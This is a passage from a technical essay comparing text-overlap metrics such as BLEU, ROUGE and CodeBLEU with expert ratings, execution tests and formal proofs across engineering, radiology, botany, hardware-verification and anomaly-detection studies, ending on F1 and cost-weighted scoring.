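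| GPT-4, simple retrieval | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o with the whole rulebook and Google's Gemini 1.0 have the same BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L scores, but GPT-4o got 83% of the verdicts right and Gemini got 53%. Tossing a coin would get 50%. Always answering "yes" would get 67%, more than Gemini, because 80 of the 120 drawings comply.

The fairest comparison uses only the drawings with printed dimensions, because only those have reference explanations. Half of them comply, so tossing a coin and always answering "yes" both give 0.50. On these drawings GPT-4o scored 0.79 and Gemini 0.51. Their overlap scores are about level, even though GPT-4o was fairly reliable and Gemini did about as well as guessing.

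Vision2Text shows the opposite mismatch. Its verdicts were almost as good as those of GPT-4o with the whole rulebook, but its BLEU-2 score was only 0.11. GPT-4o with simple retrieval had the same BLEU-2 score and got 68% of verdicts right.

On the 16 performance questions, Gemini had the highest BLEU-2 (0.27) and ROUGE-L (0.44) of any model in either study, but got seven verdicts right. GPT-4o with the whole rulebook got 15 right with a BLEU-2 of 0.23, and Vision2Text also got 15 right with a BLEU-2 of 0.12. Embedding similarity barely distinguished Gemini (0.73) from GPT-4o (0.75).

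The overlap scores were somewhat informative. In the original study, the two models with the lowest accuracy on the dimension questions, GPT-4 with retrieval and the small open model LLaVA 1.5, also had the lowest BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L scores. BLEU-2 alone was enough to rule out these two models, but it gave no reason to prefer GPT-4o to Gemini.

Small differences in these results mean little. *MCERF* ran each configuration once, and a gap of 0.02 on 120 questions amounts to two or three answers. Doris and colleagues ran LLaVA five times with differently chosen excerpts from the rulebook, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.05 on the dimension questions and 0.16 on the performance questions. The gap of 0.30 between GPT-4o and Gemini is far larger than those standard deviations, but the gaps between GPT-4o, Vision2Text and extended reasoning are not.

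### Why the explanations score as they do

One of the rules requires a wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, of at least 1525 mm. Suppose the reference explanation is "The design complies because the wheelbase is 1540 mm and the minimum is 1525 mm". One model writes:

- "The design fails because the wheelbase is 1540 mm and the minimum is 1525 mm."

Another writes:

- "The rule sets a lower limit of 1525 mm on the distance between the front and rear axles. The drawing shows 1540 mm, so the car passes with 15 mm to spare."

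The first explanation has the right numbers but the wrong conclusion. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, 14 of its 15 words and 12 of its 14 two-word sequences match the reference. Its BLEU-2 score is √(14/15 × 12/14), or 0.89, and its ROUGE-L score is 0.93.

The longer explanation is correct and more informative. Eight of its 32 words count as matches: "the" three times, "mm" twice, "and", and the two dimensions. Only two of its 31 two-word sequences, "1525 mm" and "1540 mm", occur in the reference. BLEU-2 is therefore √(8/32 × 2/31), or 0.13, and ROUGE-L is 0.26. Vision2Text averaged about the same scores.

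Length alone accounts for much of this. Suppose a model reproduced the 15-word reference exactly and then added 45 words of sound reasoning. Clipping prevents the extra words from matching reference words that have already been matched, so precision falls to 15/60 for single words and 14/59 for word pairs. BLEU-2 would be 0.24 and ROUGE-L 0.40, both below Gemini's averages on the performance questions.

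Doris and colleagues noticed that many of the models' explanations were much longer than the references, while Gemini's tended to be short. They suspect its brevity is why Gemini scored so well. *MCERF* adds that such concise explanations sometimes lacked technical detail or reached the wrong decision.

Explanations based on the mistakes behind the wrong verdicts could also use nearly the same words as correct ones, including the rule number, the name of the part and "mm". GPT-4o once read 0.9 on a drawing as 9. In two other cases it used a single dimension where the rule required the sum or difference of two, and in two more it misjudged which parts of the car a dimension spanned.

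This comparison is limited because the verdict and the explanation are different outputs. A model can correctly answer "no" for a bad reason, or reason well and still give the wrong verdict. *MCERF* attributes the low overlap of its better systems to explanations that were accurate but differently worded. That is plausible, but neither team reported engineers' ratings of the explanations. The results show that BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L can't stand in for compliance accuracy, but qualified readers would have to assess the explanations to determine whether these metrics track their quality.

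Doris and colleagues suggest collecting more reference explanations. As with the relief valve, these would raise the scores of correct answers that are worded differently, but the explanation that says "fails" would still score 0.89.

### Answers about plants, rated by an expert

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3, two open models from Meta, to answer questions in French about botanical descriptions. They used 16,962 question–answer pairs that experts had verified, and each question came with the description that contained the answer. A biodiversity expert then rated 100 random outputs from a separate test set, scoring each from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and use of botanical terms.

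The expert considered the answers nearly perfect, with average ratings of 4.74 for accuracy and 4.78 for terminology. On a scale of 0 to 100, BLEU averaged 51 and ROUGE-L 77, and 22% of the answers matched the reference exactly. The BLEU average isn't comparable with the expert's ratings, since a score of 51 doesn't mean that 51% of the content is correct.

It is more useful to ask whether the answers with higher scores also had higher ratings. Nainia and colleagues measured this with correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one:

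| Score | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.42 |

For terminology, no score had a correlation above 0.11. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, had the highest correlation with accuracy, but its lead is too small to be reliable with only 100 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.02 to 0.40 for BLEU and about 0.13 to 0.49 for BERTScore.

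One of the paper's examples shows how a correct answer can get a low overlap score. It uses a description of a climbing plant with white hairs on the underside of its leaflets and red hairs on the stalk that bears them, and the question is what colour the hairs on the underside are. The reference answer is "The hairs are white". The model answered that the underside of the leaflets "is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs", and the expert gave this answer 5 for accuracy, completeness and fluency.

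In the paper's English version, the reference has four words and the answer has 14, counting "semi-erect" as two. At most two words appear in both in the same order, "the" and either "white" or "hairs". ROUGE-L is therefore 2 × 2/(4 + 14), or 0.22, as the paper reports. No two consecutive words match, so BLEU would be 0 without smoothing, and the paper reports 1.7 out of 100.

Suppose the model had taken the colour from the wrong part of the plant and answered "The hairs are red". That answer would have a ROUGE-L of 0.75 and a BLEU-2 of 0.71. A model could easily make this mistake, because the description mentions both colours.

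In another example, the reference was at fault. The model was asked what the base of the leaves is like, and it answered that the base is wedge-shaped. The reference also described the tip of the leaf, which was not part of the question. The expert gave the answer full marks for accuracy and completeness, but its BLEU score was 8.

### How far the plant study goes

The ratings were close to the maximum, which limits what the correlations can show. If the expert gave whole-number ratings, an average of 4.74 over 100 answers means at most 26 answers got less than 5 for accuracy. The other 74 or more had identical ratings, but their BLEU scores would still have varied with their wording. That variation could not reflect any difference in rated accuracy, so even a good metric would have had a modest correlation. The correlations might well be higher on a sample with more wrong answers.

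This matters most for terminology, where at most 22 answers lost a mark. The expert's terminology ratings hardly correlated even with the same expert's accuracy ratings (0.16), so their near-zero correlations with BLEU and the other scores are weak evidence that those scores miss wrong terms. Worked examples, such as the one on yield strength and tensile strength, show the problem more directly.

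The narrow range of ratings doesn't fully explain the weak correlation, though. Accuracy and completeness both averaged above 4.5, yet they correlated at 0.52, more than twice the correlation between BLEU and accuracy. Since only one expert gave ratings, there is no way to tell how much of the remaining scatter comes from that person's judgement. Nainia and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend several raters in future work.

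Their abstract also warns that answers with high scores may contain critical errors or omissions. The paper's three examples don't show this, because all are good answers that scored lower than they deserved. The closest case is a list of plant organs that left out the peduncle, a stalk that carries flowers. It had a BLEU score of 51 and a BERTScore of 0.96, and the expert took off one point for completeness. The sample had so few inaccurate answers that the study could hardly have found many with high scores.

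### Telecom questions and the meaning of consistency

*Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (Caraus, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) used 105 exercises from a wireless communications textbook, with reference answers from its official solution manual. About 60% were conceptual and 40% needed a derivation or calculation. Two open models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 32B, answered each question 20 times. The study scored every answer by overlap with the reference, by embedding similarity and with an LLM judge that gave marks from 0 to 10.

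All three methods ranked Gemma as more accurate than DeepSeek. About 40% of Gemma's BLEU scores were above 0.6, compared with 5% of DeepSeek's. Gemma's average embedding similarity was 0.4 and DeepSeek's was 0.3, and the judge also gave Gemma higher marks. An evaluator who only needed to choose between these two models would have picked Gemma using any of the scores.

When asked the same question repeatedly, DeepSeek gave more consistent answers than Gemma as measured by the overlap scores BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, but Gemma was more consistent as measured by embedding similarity and the judge's marks.

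For an engineer, a model is consistent if its answer stays the same, however it is worded. One exercise asks which of several systems can't transmit in both directions, and the correct answer is "pager, TV broadcast". A model that writes "TV broadcast, pager" the next time has given the same answer, but the two replies share no three-word sequence, so the BLEU score between them is 0. A model that replied "pager" 20 times would be perfectly consistent but would omit half the answer each time.

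Caraus and colleagues' measure of lexical consistency has another weakness. They calculated the overlap between each answer and the next, then took the standard deviation of those overlaps. If a model reworded its answer completely every time, every overlap would be close to zero, so the standard deviation would be too, and the model would appear highly consistent. DeepSeek's advantage could therefore reflect either stable wording or uniformly low overlaps.

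No telecom engineer rated the answers, so the agreement on accuracy doesn't prove that any of the scores was right. The paper also describes the judge inconsistently, as a separate model in one place and as the same model that wrote the answers in another. If Gemma and DeepSeek each marked their own answers, their marks can't be compared. For the calculation questions, checking the final values against the solution manual would have been more informative than any of the three methods.

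### Radiologists' error counts

Radiology offers a stronger test. A radiology report resembles an inspection report because a specialist looks at an image and records what is present, absent or changed. Readers of both need to know about specific errors, which experts can count.

*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with errors that board-certified radiologists marked in computer-written reports. The errors included false findings, omissions, wrong locations and wrong severities, and the radiologists marked each as clinically significant or not. The data cover 624 reports, with three candidates for each of 208 examinations.

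The team used Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares reports in pairs and measures whether the one with the higher score tends to have more or fewer errors. A useful score should have a clearly negative tau, because better reports have fewer errors. The table gives the results for clinically significant errors, with 95% confidence intervals. GREEN is a language model built to find and list errors in radiology reports.

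| Score | All 624 reports together | Reports on the same examination |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.03) |
| BERTScore | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) | −0.16 (−0.26 to −0.06) |
| GREEN | −0.18 (−0.25 to −0.12) | −0.20 (−0.30 to −0.09) |

Across all the reports, neither BLEU nor ROUGE (−0.04) had a detectable relation to the number of significant errors. Among reports on the same examination, higher BLEU scores were weakly associated with fewer significant errors (tau = −0.15). If there were no ties, this would mean that the report with the higher BLEU score had fewer errors in about 58 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. GREEN's figure corresponds to about 60. The two results come from different sets of examinations, 89 for BLEU and 159 for GREEN, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

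The columns probably differ because reports on the same examination share a reference, whose length and phrasing affect all three candidates alike, while references vary between examinations. A short reference in stock phrases is much easier to match than a long description of an unusual case, so BLEU scores from different examinations reflect that difference as well as the quality of the reports. This fits BLEU's original purpose, which was to compare systems on the same sentences. A fixed pass mark, such as 0.4 for every answer, therefore has little justification, even where BLEU can help to rank alternatives.

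Raw error counts have a similar problem. *RaTEScore* (2024) points out that a one-sentence report with one error gets the same count as a 20-sentence report with one error. For its own sentence-level data, it divided the number of errors by the number that could have occurred. This problem, too, mostly disappears when the candidates describe the same examination.

*RaTEScore* is a score for medical text that picks out the medical terms in the two reports being compared, matches synonyms, accounts for negation and gives more weight to the terms that matter for the diagnosis. On a public set of reports, it reached a Kendall correlation of 0.527 with the average number of errors found by six radiologists, higher than BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and the other scores tested. The score's developers reported this figure, and they used different reports from those used for GREEN, so the two scores' correlations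 can't be compared directly. Averaging the six radiologists' counts also removes much of the noise in individual judgements, which raises the correlation that any score can reach.

Radiology studies differ on how BLEU compares with embedding similarity scores such as BERTScore. According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, an earlier study by Yu and colleagues found that BLEU didn't match radiologists' judgements and that BERTScore was more reliable. *ReXamine-Global* (2024) tested scores on 40 generated reports from each of six hospitals in different countries. At five of the six, BLEU-2 was more strongly related to the experts' assessments than BERTScore was.

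The style of the reference reports strongly affected BLEU-2's correlation with the expert scores in that study. With the hospitals' original reports as references, the correlation ranged from −0.20 in Saudi Arabia to −0.48 in Australia. With standardised versions, it weakened to −0.10 in Australia and from −0.35 to −0.06 in Taiwan, but stayed at −0.20 in Saudi Arabia. These estimates are rough because each hospital supplied only forty reports, but they show that a correlation measured on one hospital's reports may not hold for another's.

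## Scoring code and hardware specifications: overlap against execution and proof

Code is the cleanest test of whether an overlap score tracks correctness, because nobody has to rate the output. Two radiologists can disagree about whether a report contains an error, but an evaluator can run a model's code and see what it does. For some hardware code, a program can prove whether the output means the same as the reference.

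### One operator and two names

Suppose the reference answer is a short Python function that decides whether a relief valve must open:

```
def must_vent(pressure, limit):
    return pressure >= limit
```

One model copies it but writes `<=` instead of `>=`. With a limit of 10 bar, its valve would open at 9 bar and stay shut at 11. Another model gets the logic right but chooses shorter names:

```
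def must_vent(p, p_max):
    return p >= p_max
```

Each function has 12 words if every bracket, comma, colon and operator counts as one.

| Model's function | Behaviour | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<=` instead of `>=` | reversed | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| shorter names | correct | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The reversed operator is near the end, so it changes only two n-grams of each length above one. The shorter names replace four words spread over both lines, so no 4-gram matches. With SQuAD's normalisation, the reversed function would get full marks even on exact match, just as ">5" did against "<5".

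Running the functions once with a pressure of 11 and a limit of 10 reveals the error, because the reference and the renamed function return True but the reversed function returns False.

### Random programs with built-in checksums

Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for decompilation, using 1,024 programs, in *Beyond BLEU: A Semantic Evaluation Method for Code Translation*, which shares only its main title with the botanical study. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a decompiler tries to translate those instructions back into a higher-level language. The decompiled code is correct if it behaves like the original, however different it looks.

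The team generated the programs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs for testing compilers. Each program combines the values it calculates into a checksum, a number that almost always changes if any of them changes. The team compiled and ran each program to get the correct checksum. LLM Compiler, a model from Meta, then translated the compiled program into LLVM code, an intermediate language that many compilers use. The team compiled and ran the translation, then compared its checksum with the correct one. To calculate BLEU, they compared the processor instructions of the original program with those of the recompiled translation.

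They used two compiler settings, O0, which leaves the program much as its author wrote it, and O3, which rearranges it heavily to make it faster. LLM Compiler got 338 programs right at O0 (33%) and 643 at O3 (63%). In the table, BLEU-1 counts only single words, BLEU-4 is ordinary BLEU, and CodeBLEU is a version adapted to program code. The correlation is between the score and whether the checksum was right.

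| Setting | Score | Mean, correct programs | Mean, wrong programs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | BLEU-1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| O0 | BLEU-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| O0 | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| O3 | BLEU-1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| O3 | BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| O3 | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

At O0, correct and wrong programs had the same average BLEU-4 score, and BLEU-1 was slightly higher for the wrong ones. The paper's abstract reports BLEU correlations of −0.13 to 0.35, but the 0.35 is for CodeBLEU, and ordinary BLEU never exceeded 0.18. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation.

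One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong program can score so well. The processor instruction `lea` calculates a memory address without reading what is stored there. A decompiler that mistakes it for a load from memory changes only one instruction in the text, but the program now works with a different value.

The study scored only translations that compiled, which were 566 of the 1,024 at O0 and 919 at O3. Its results therefore don't show whether BLEU would detect code that doesn't compile, though a compiler does that anyway. The programs were random and don't look much like code that people write, and the results come from one run of one model.

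### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair BLEU by adding information about the structure of the code. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts, each with a weight of 0.25 in their worked examples:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

- BLEU is the ordinary score.
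- BLEU_weight counts single words, but gives the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of other words.
- Match_ast compares syntax trees, which show how a program is built up from statements and expressions. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the answer. The program first removes the leaves of the trees, where the names of variables are.
- Match_df compares data flow, meaning which variable each value comes from. The program first renames all variables in order of appearance, so the model's choice of names doesn't matter.

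In one of the paper's examples, a function returns *x* when it should return *y*. It still scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU, and the syntax trees match completely, so the mistake shows up only when the data flow is compared.

Two further examples show the benefit. One function has several faults, including a variable that the code never declares and a missing bracket. The other is correct and differs from its reference only in a variable name. BLEU gives them almost the same score, 75.4 and 75.7, while CodeBLEU gives the faulty function 69.7 and the correct one 88.0. (These are the figures in the paper's text. A caption has lower ones for the correct function.)

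CodeBLEU also scores the wrong relief-valve function above the correct one. The operator is a leaf of the syntax tree, and the CodeBLEU program removes it before comparing the trees, so they match. The data flow matches too, because both functions compare the same two values. The function with the reversed operator gets (0.83 + 0.95 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.94, and the correct function with shorter names gets (0 + 0.80 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.70. The gap is smaller than with BLEU.

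Ren and colleagues found that the score correlated better than BLEU with ratings from ten programmers. A later, less favourable study, *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022), compared six automatic scores with developers' ratings of how helpful generated code was. For short Python answers to programmers' questions, no score reliably identified which of two models the developers preferred when the models' scores were less than 5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The team recommended ChrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, over both BLEU and CodeBLEU. In the decompilation study, CodeBLEU was the best of the three scores at O3 but was no use at O0.

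### Simulated circuits and pass@k

Engineers design digital circuits by writing code in languages such as Verilog, and can simulate a design before manufacturing. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 156 exercises from a teaching website. It feeds the same input signals to the model's circuit and a reference circuit, and counts the model's as correct if the outputs agree.

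In plots for two of the exercises, the BLEU scores of correct and wrong attempts by the same model overlap so much that no pass mark would separate them. All attempts at an exercise share one reference, so differences between references can't explain this overlap. Such differences did explain some of BLEU's trouble with the radiology reports, where the examinations being compared had different references.

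VerilogEval reports pass@k instead, a measure that earlier work on Python code had made common. It is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes the tests, averaged over all problems. Trying each problem exactly *k* times would give a noisy estimate, so the evaluator collects a larger number of attempts, *n*, and counts the *c* that pass. The estimate for a single problem is

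$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only failures. If 5 of 20 attempts pass, pass@1 is 5/20, or 0.25. There are 15,504 possible sets of five attempts, and 3,003 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or 0.81.

The same model can thus score 25% or 81% on the same problem, depending on whether it gets one attempt or five. The higher figure suits a team that will test all five attempts and keep one that works. An engineer who asks once and uses the answer needs the one-attempt score, pass@1.

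### Proving that two assertions mean the same

Simulation checks a circuit only on the inputs that somebody tries, while formal verification proves mathematically that the circuit has a certain property for every possible input. Engineers state the property as an assertion, a line of code that describes what must always be true of the circuit's signals.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FVEval*, tested whether models could write such assertions from an English description. One part uses 79 expert-written assertions for common components such as queues, counters and memories. The model receives the description and the surrounding code, and its assertion should mean the same as the expert's.

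A commercial verification tool called Jasper checks this by searching for any behaviour of the signals, over any number of clock cycles, in which the expert's assertion holds and the model's fails. If the tool proves there is none, the expert's assertion implies the model's. It then repeats the search with the assertions swapped. If each implies the other, they are equivalent, and the model's answer is correct. If the implication holds in only one direction, FVEval counts the answer as partially correct. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-way test and requires both assertions to share the same clock and the same assumptions about the circuit's surroundings.

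One item concerns an arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection. The description says that the arbiter must never be "on hold or busy or on continued grant at the same time". The expert's assertion allows at most one of the three signals `hold`, `busy` and `cont_gnt` to be on. Three signals have eight combinations, and four of them satisfy this rule. GPT-4o wrote

`!(busy && hold && cont_gnt)`

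which forbids only the case where all three are on and so allows seven combinations. Whenever the expert's assertion holds, GPT-4o's holds as well, but a faulty arbiter with two signals on would break the expert's rule and satisfy GPT-4o's. The answer counted as partially correct. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out every pair of signals in a much longer expression, and the tool proved it equivalent.

Token F1 ranks the two answers in the opposite order. The expert used a built-in function instead of writing out the pairs. If we compare only the conditions and count each symbol as a word, GPT-4o's condition has 8 words and shares 6 of them with the expert's 13-word condition, for a token F1 of 0.57. The correct answer's condition also shares 6 words with the expert's but has 32 in total, so its F1 is 0.27.

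The full results show how little BLEU had to do with correctness:

| Model | Equivalent | Equivalent or one-way implication | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 58% | 0.503 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38% | 56% | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 35% | 0.464 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 38% | 0.484 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 30% | 0.525 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 22% | 0.491 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the highest BLEU score of the eight models tested but got only 16 of the 79 assertions right. GPT-4o had a lower BLEU score and got 36 right, so choosing the model with the highest BLEU score would have meant choosing a less accurate one. Kang and colleagues report correlations of 0.06 and 0.09 between BLEU and correctness.

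They defend partial credit by arguing that the descriptions are often ambiguous. The arbiter's description is a fair example, since someone could read it as forbidding only all three conditions at once. An answer close to the expert's may be a useful start for an engineer who will review the assertion, but an assertion that is too weak gives false confidence to an engineer who relies on it to catch faults.

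### Newer models on the same test

*FVRuleLearner* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and found cases where BLEU and correctness moved in opposite directions. With three worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average BLEU score on the expert-written assertions rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but its share of correct answers fell from 60% to 50%. The examples are laid out like the references, and copying that layout probably raises the overlap whether or not the logic is right.

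The study held back only a fifth of the 79 assertions for testing, so the fall amounts to one or two answers. On 60 machine-generated items, BLEU also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, while correctness fell from 53% to 47%. On 200 items from open-source circuits, both rose slightly. The study's method, which supplies the model with rules learned from earlier mistakes, raised Claude's BLEU to 0.74 and its correctness to 87% on the expert-written items. BLEU can therefore rise whether or not correctness improves.

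The most recent scores on the expert-written test are much higher than those of 2024. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *QiMeng-CodeV-SVA* a pass@1 of 71.8% for GPT-5, 74.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 75.8% for CodeV-SVA-14B, a far smaller model they trained for this task. GPT-4o reached 64.1%, compared with 46% in FVEval.

We can't attribute all of that rise to better models. Wu and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4o, but also asked experts to recheck the test and correct or remove faulty items. A proof that the model's assertion differs from the expert's counts against the model even if the expert's is wrong.

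### Where tests and proofs fall short

Tests can also be too easy. Suppose a model writes `>` instead of `>=` in the relief valve function, and the only tests use pressures of 9 and 11 bar. The function passes both, but it keeps the valve shut at exactly 10 bar, when it must open. VerilogEval combines hand-picked inputs with random ones, in some cases over several thousand clock cycles, but tests like these can't cover every possible input. One common exercise, for example, is to count the ones in a 255-bit input, which has 2²⁵⁵ possible values. The decompilation study avoided the problem because a Csmith program takes no input, so a single run covers everything it does.

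A proof can also be weak because the assertion it proves is trivial. In another part of FVEval, the model receives only the circuit and chooses what to assert. There is no expert's assertion to compare with, so an answer counts as correct if the tool can prove it for that circuit, and the tool can prove even "1 is true". *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) therefore adds a vacuity check, which tests whether the situation an assertion describes can ever occur. Its system also feeds the tool's error messages back to the model. On one type of circuit, 86% of the system's first attempts were provable, compared with 37% for GPT-4o in 2024.

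Wu and colleagues give an example of an empty assertion that is hard to spot. It was meant to say that a circuit negates a number when a control signal is on and leaves it unchanged when the signal is off. The model left out two pairs of brackets, which changed how the language groups the parts and made the assertion true of every circuit. The tool proved it, and an LLM judge approved it. Every symbol in it also occurs in the correctly bracketed version, giving it a token F1 of 0.91. The team found the error only when they had a model translate the assertion into English and back, and the tool showed that the new assertion wasn't equivalent to the original.

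*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) stresses that proving an assertion against a circuit shows only that the two agree, and the circuit may be wrong. If a bug makes a counter skip a value, the tool will prove an assertion that the counter skips that value. One remedy is mutation testing, in which engineers insert known faults into a correct circuit and count how many the assertion detects. The result depends on how closely those faults resemble designers' real mistakes.

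Running code also requires more resources than counting words. Ren and colleagues objected to execution because each programming language needs its own set-up, and FVEval depends on a commercial tool. Evtikhiev and colleagues add that a set of tests can't distinguish between models that fail nearly all of them. This was a real problem in 2022 but is much less of one now. Tests also don't measure whether a colleague could read and maintain the code.

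These are reasons to write better tests and to have somebody read the code, but not to use BLEU instead. A test with gaps lets some wrong code through, but it doesn't reject a correct function just because its variable names differ from those in the reference solution.

### Comparing requirements instead of code

One recent result is more encouraging for similarity scores. In *EstRTL*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether a circuit was correct without writing a test for it. They had four models write Verilog for the 156 VerilogEval exercises. Each model then read the finished code and inferred the requirements, writing them in English. The team used embedding similarity to compare these with the original requirements.

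For all four models, circuits that passed the simulation had clearly higher similarity than those that failed, and the two groups overlapped only a little. This is probably because an English description leaves out the names and coding style that distort BLEU, so two circuits that do the same thing in different ways should get similar descriptions.

Xiong and colleagues then built a score that combines embedding similarity with a comparison of keywords and a rating from a language model. It agreed with the simulation on 73% to 78% of the circuits. How good that is depends on how many circuits were correct in the first place, since an evaluator who simply accepted everything would be right about all of those:

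| Model that wrote the code | Circuits that passed simulation | Agreement of the score with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 78% |
| Qwen-Plus | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67% | 73% |

For Qwen3-32B, the score is far better than accepting everything, but for DeepSeek-Chat it is only six percentage points better. Of the 75 DeepSeek-Chat circuits it rejected, 33 were correct. The team chose the pass mark by trying several values in the same experiments, so agreement may be lower on new designs.

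The keyword comparison again penalises text for missing particular words. In the paper's example of a circuit that counts ones, the score is only 0.5 out of 1, partly because the regenerated text lacks the words "implement" and "circuit".

Some errors would probably be hard to detect after the translation into English too. One exercise asks for the inverse of *b* in the upper half of the output and the inverse of *a* in the lower half. A model wrote `{~a,~b}` where the reference has `{~b,~a}`. The two expressions contain the same symbols, so their token F1 is 1.00. An accurate description of the wrong circuit would differ from the original requirement only in swapping *a* and *b*. The embeddings of the two texts may hardly differ, whereas a simulation shows the error as soon as *a* and *b* have different values.

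## Scoring labels and lists: what classification F1 leaves out

Some technical tasks call for labels or lists rather than sentences or code. A model may sort maintenance records by urgency, pull part names out of inspection reports or list the rules that apply to a design. The evaluator can then count right and wrong items, and classification F1 combines the counts into one number. Wording hardly affects this number, but F1 doesn't measure how serious each mistake would be.

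### A missed fault against a false alarm

Suppose a plant has 1,000 maintenance records, of which 20 describe a safety-critical fault. Model A flags 12 of the 20 and nothing else. Model B flags 19 of them, along with 15 harmless records. A false alarm has a weight of 1, for the time an engineer needs to read the record and dismiss it, and a missed fault has a weight of 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
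|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12/12 = 1.00 | 19/34 = 0.56 |
| Recall | 12/20 = 0.60 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Cost of missed faults | 800 | 100 |
| Cost of false alarms | 0 | 15 |
| Total cost | 800 | 115 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is higher for A, but A costs seven times as much. A has seven more misses and B has 15 more false alarms, so the plant can choose between them without knowing the exact cost of a miss. B is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than 15/7 (about 2.1) times as much as a false alarm.

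One remedy is F-beta, a version of F1 with an adjustable weight on recall:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{PR}{\beta^2 P + R} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

Setting β to 1 gives F1. With β at 2, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.83, and the ranking changes once β passes 1.13. Researchers don't always choose a different β. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023), for example, defines F-beta and then fixes β at 1.

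With β at 10, each miss has 100 times the weight of a false alarm, and the last two terms of the formula add up to the cost in the table. F-beta isn't the same as cost, because it also depends on the number of true positives. A program that flags all 1,000 records misses nothing and raises 980 false alarms. It gets a higher F10 than Model A, 0.67 compared with 0.60, even though it costs 980 units and Model A costs 800. If the plant can estimate the cost of each kind of error even roughly, it should calculate the total cost directly.

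F1 also depends on how common the faults are in the test set. Suppose an evaluator includes 200 critical records in a test of 1,000 to have more cases to learn from, and both models keep the same error rates. A still scores 0.75. B finds 190 of the 200 and raises only about 12 false alarms, because there are fewer harmless records to misjudge. Its F1 rises to 0.95, which reverses the ranking even though neither model has changed.

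### When F1 is the right choice

F1 has an advantage over accuracy when the cases of interest are rare. A program that never flags anything labels 980 of the plant's records correctly, for an accuracy of 98.0%. Model B's accuracy is only 0.4 points higher, at 98.4%, which makes the model look almost worthless. The program's F1 is 0, because the formula leaves out harmless records that a model correctly ignores. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detector* gives the rarity of anomalies as the reason F1 is the most common measure in anomaly detection, the search for unusual behaviour in sensor data and other records.

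F1 is also sound when a miss and a false alarm are about equally harmful. Model A makes 8 errors and B makes 16, so A is better by that standard. F1 comes closest to weighting the two errors equally when scores are high. At low scores, an extra miss lowers F1 much more than an extra false alarm, because a miss also removes a true positive.

*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses language models to help train a detector for server data. With the small model Phi-2, the detector had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.25. With GPT-3.5, it had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.41. For every 100 anomalies, the Phi-2 version missed about 75 and raised 5 false alarms, while the GPT-3.5 version missed 59 and raised 35. The GPT-3.5 version has the higher F1 (0.46 against 0.39), although it makes more errors in total. It would be the better choice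 only if a miss were at least twice as harmful as a false alarm. A reader can work this out from precision and recall, but not from F1 alone.

### Averaging over fault classes

With more than two labels, each class has its own F1, and the evaluator has to combine them. Suppose a model assigns one of three fault types to each of 1,000 records:

| Fault type | Records | Labelled correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
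| Lubrication | 600 | 580 | 0.96 |
| Electrical | 380 | 365 | 0.94 |
| Crack | 20 | 2 | 0.18 |

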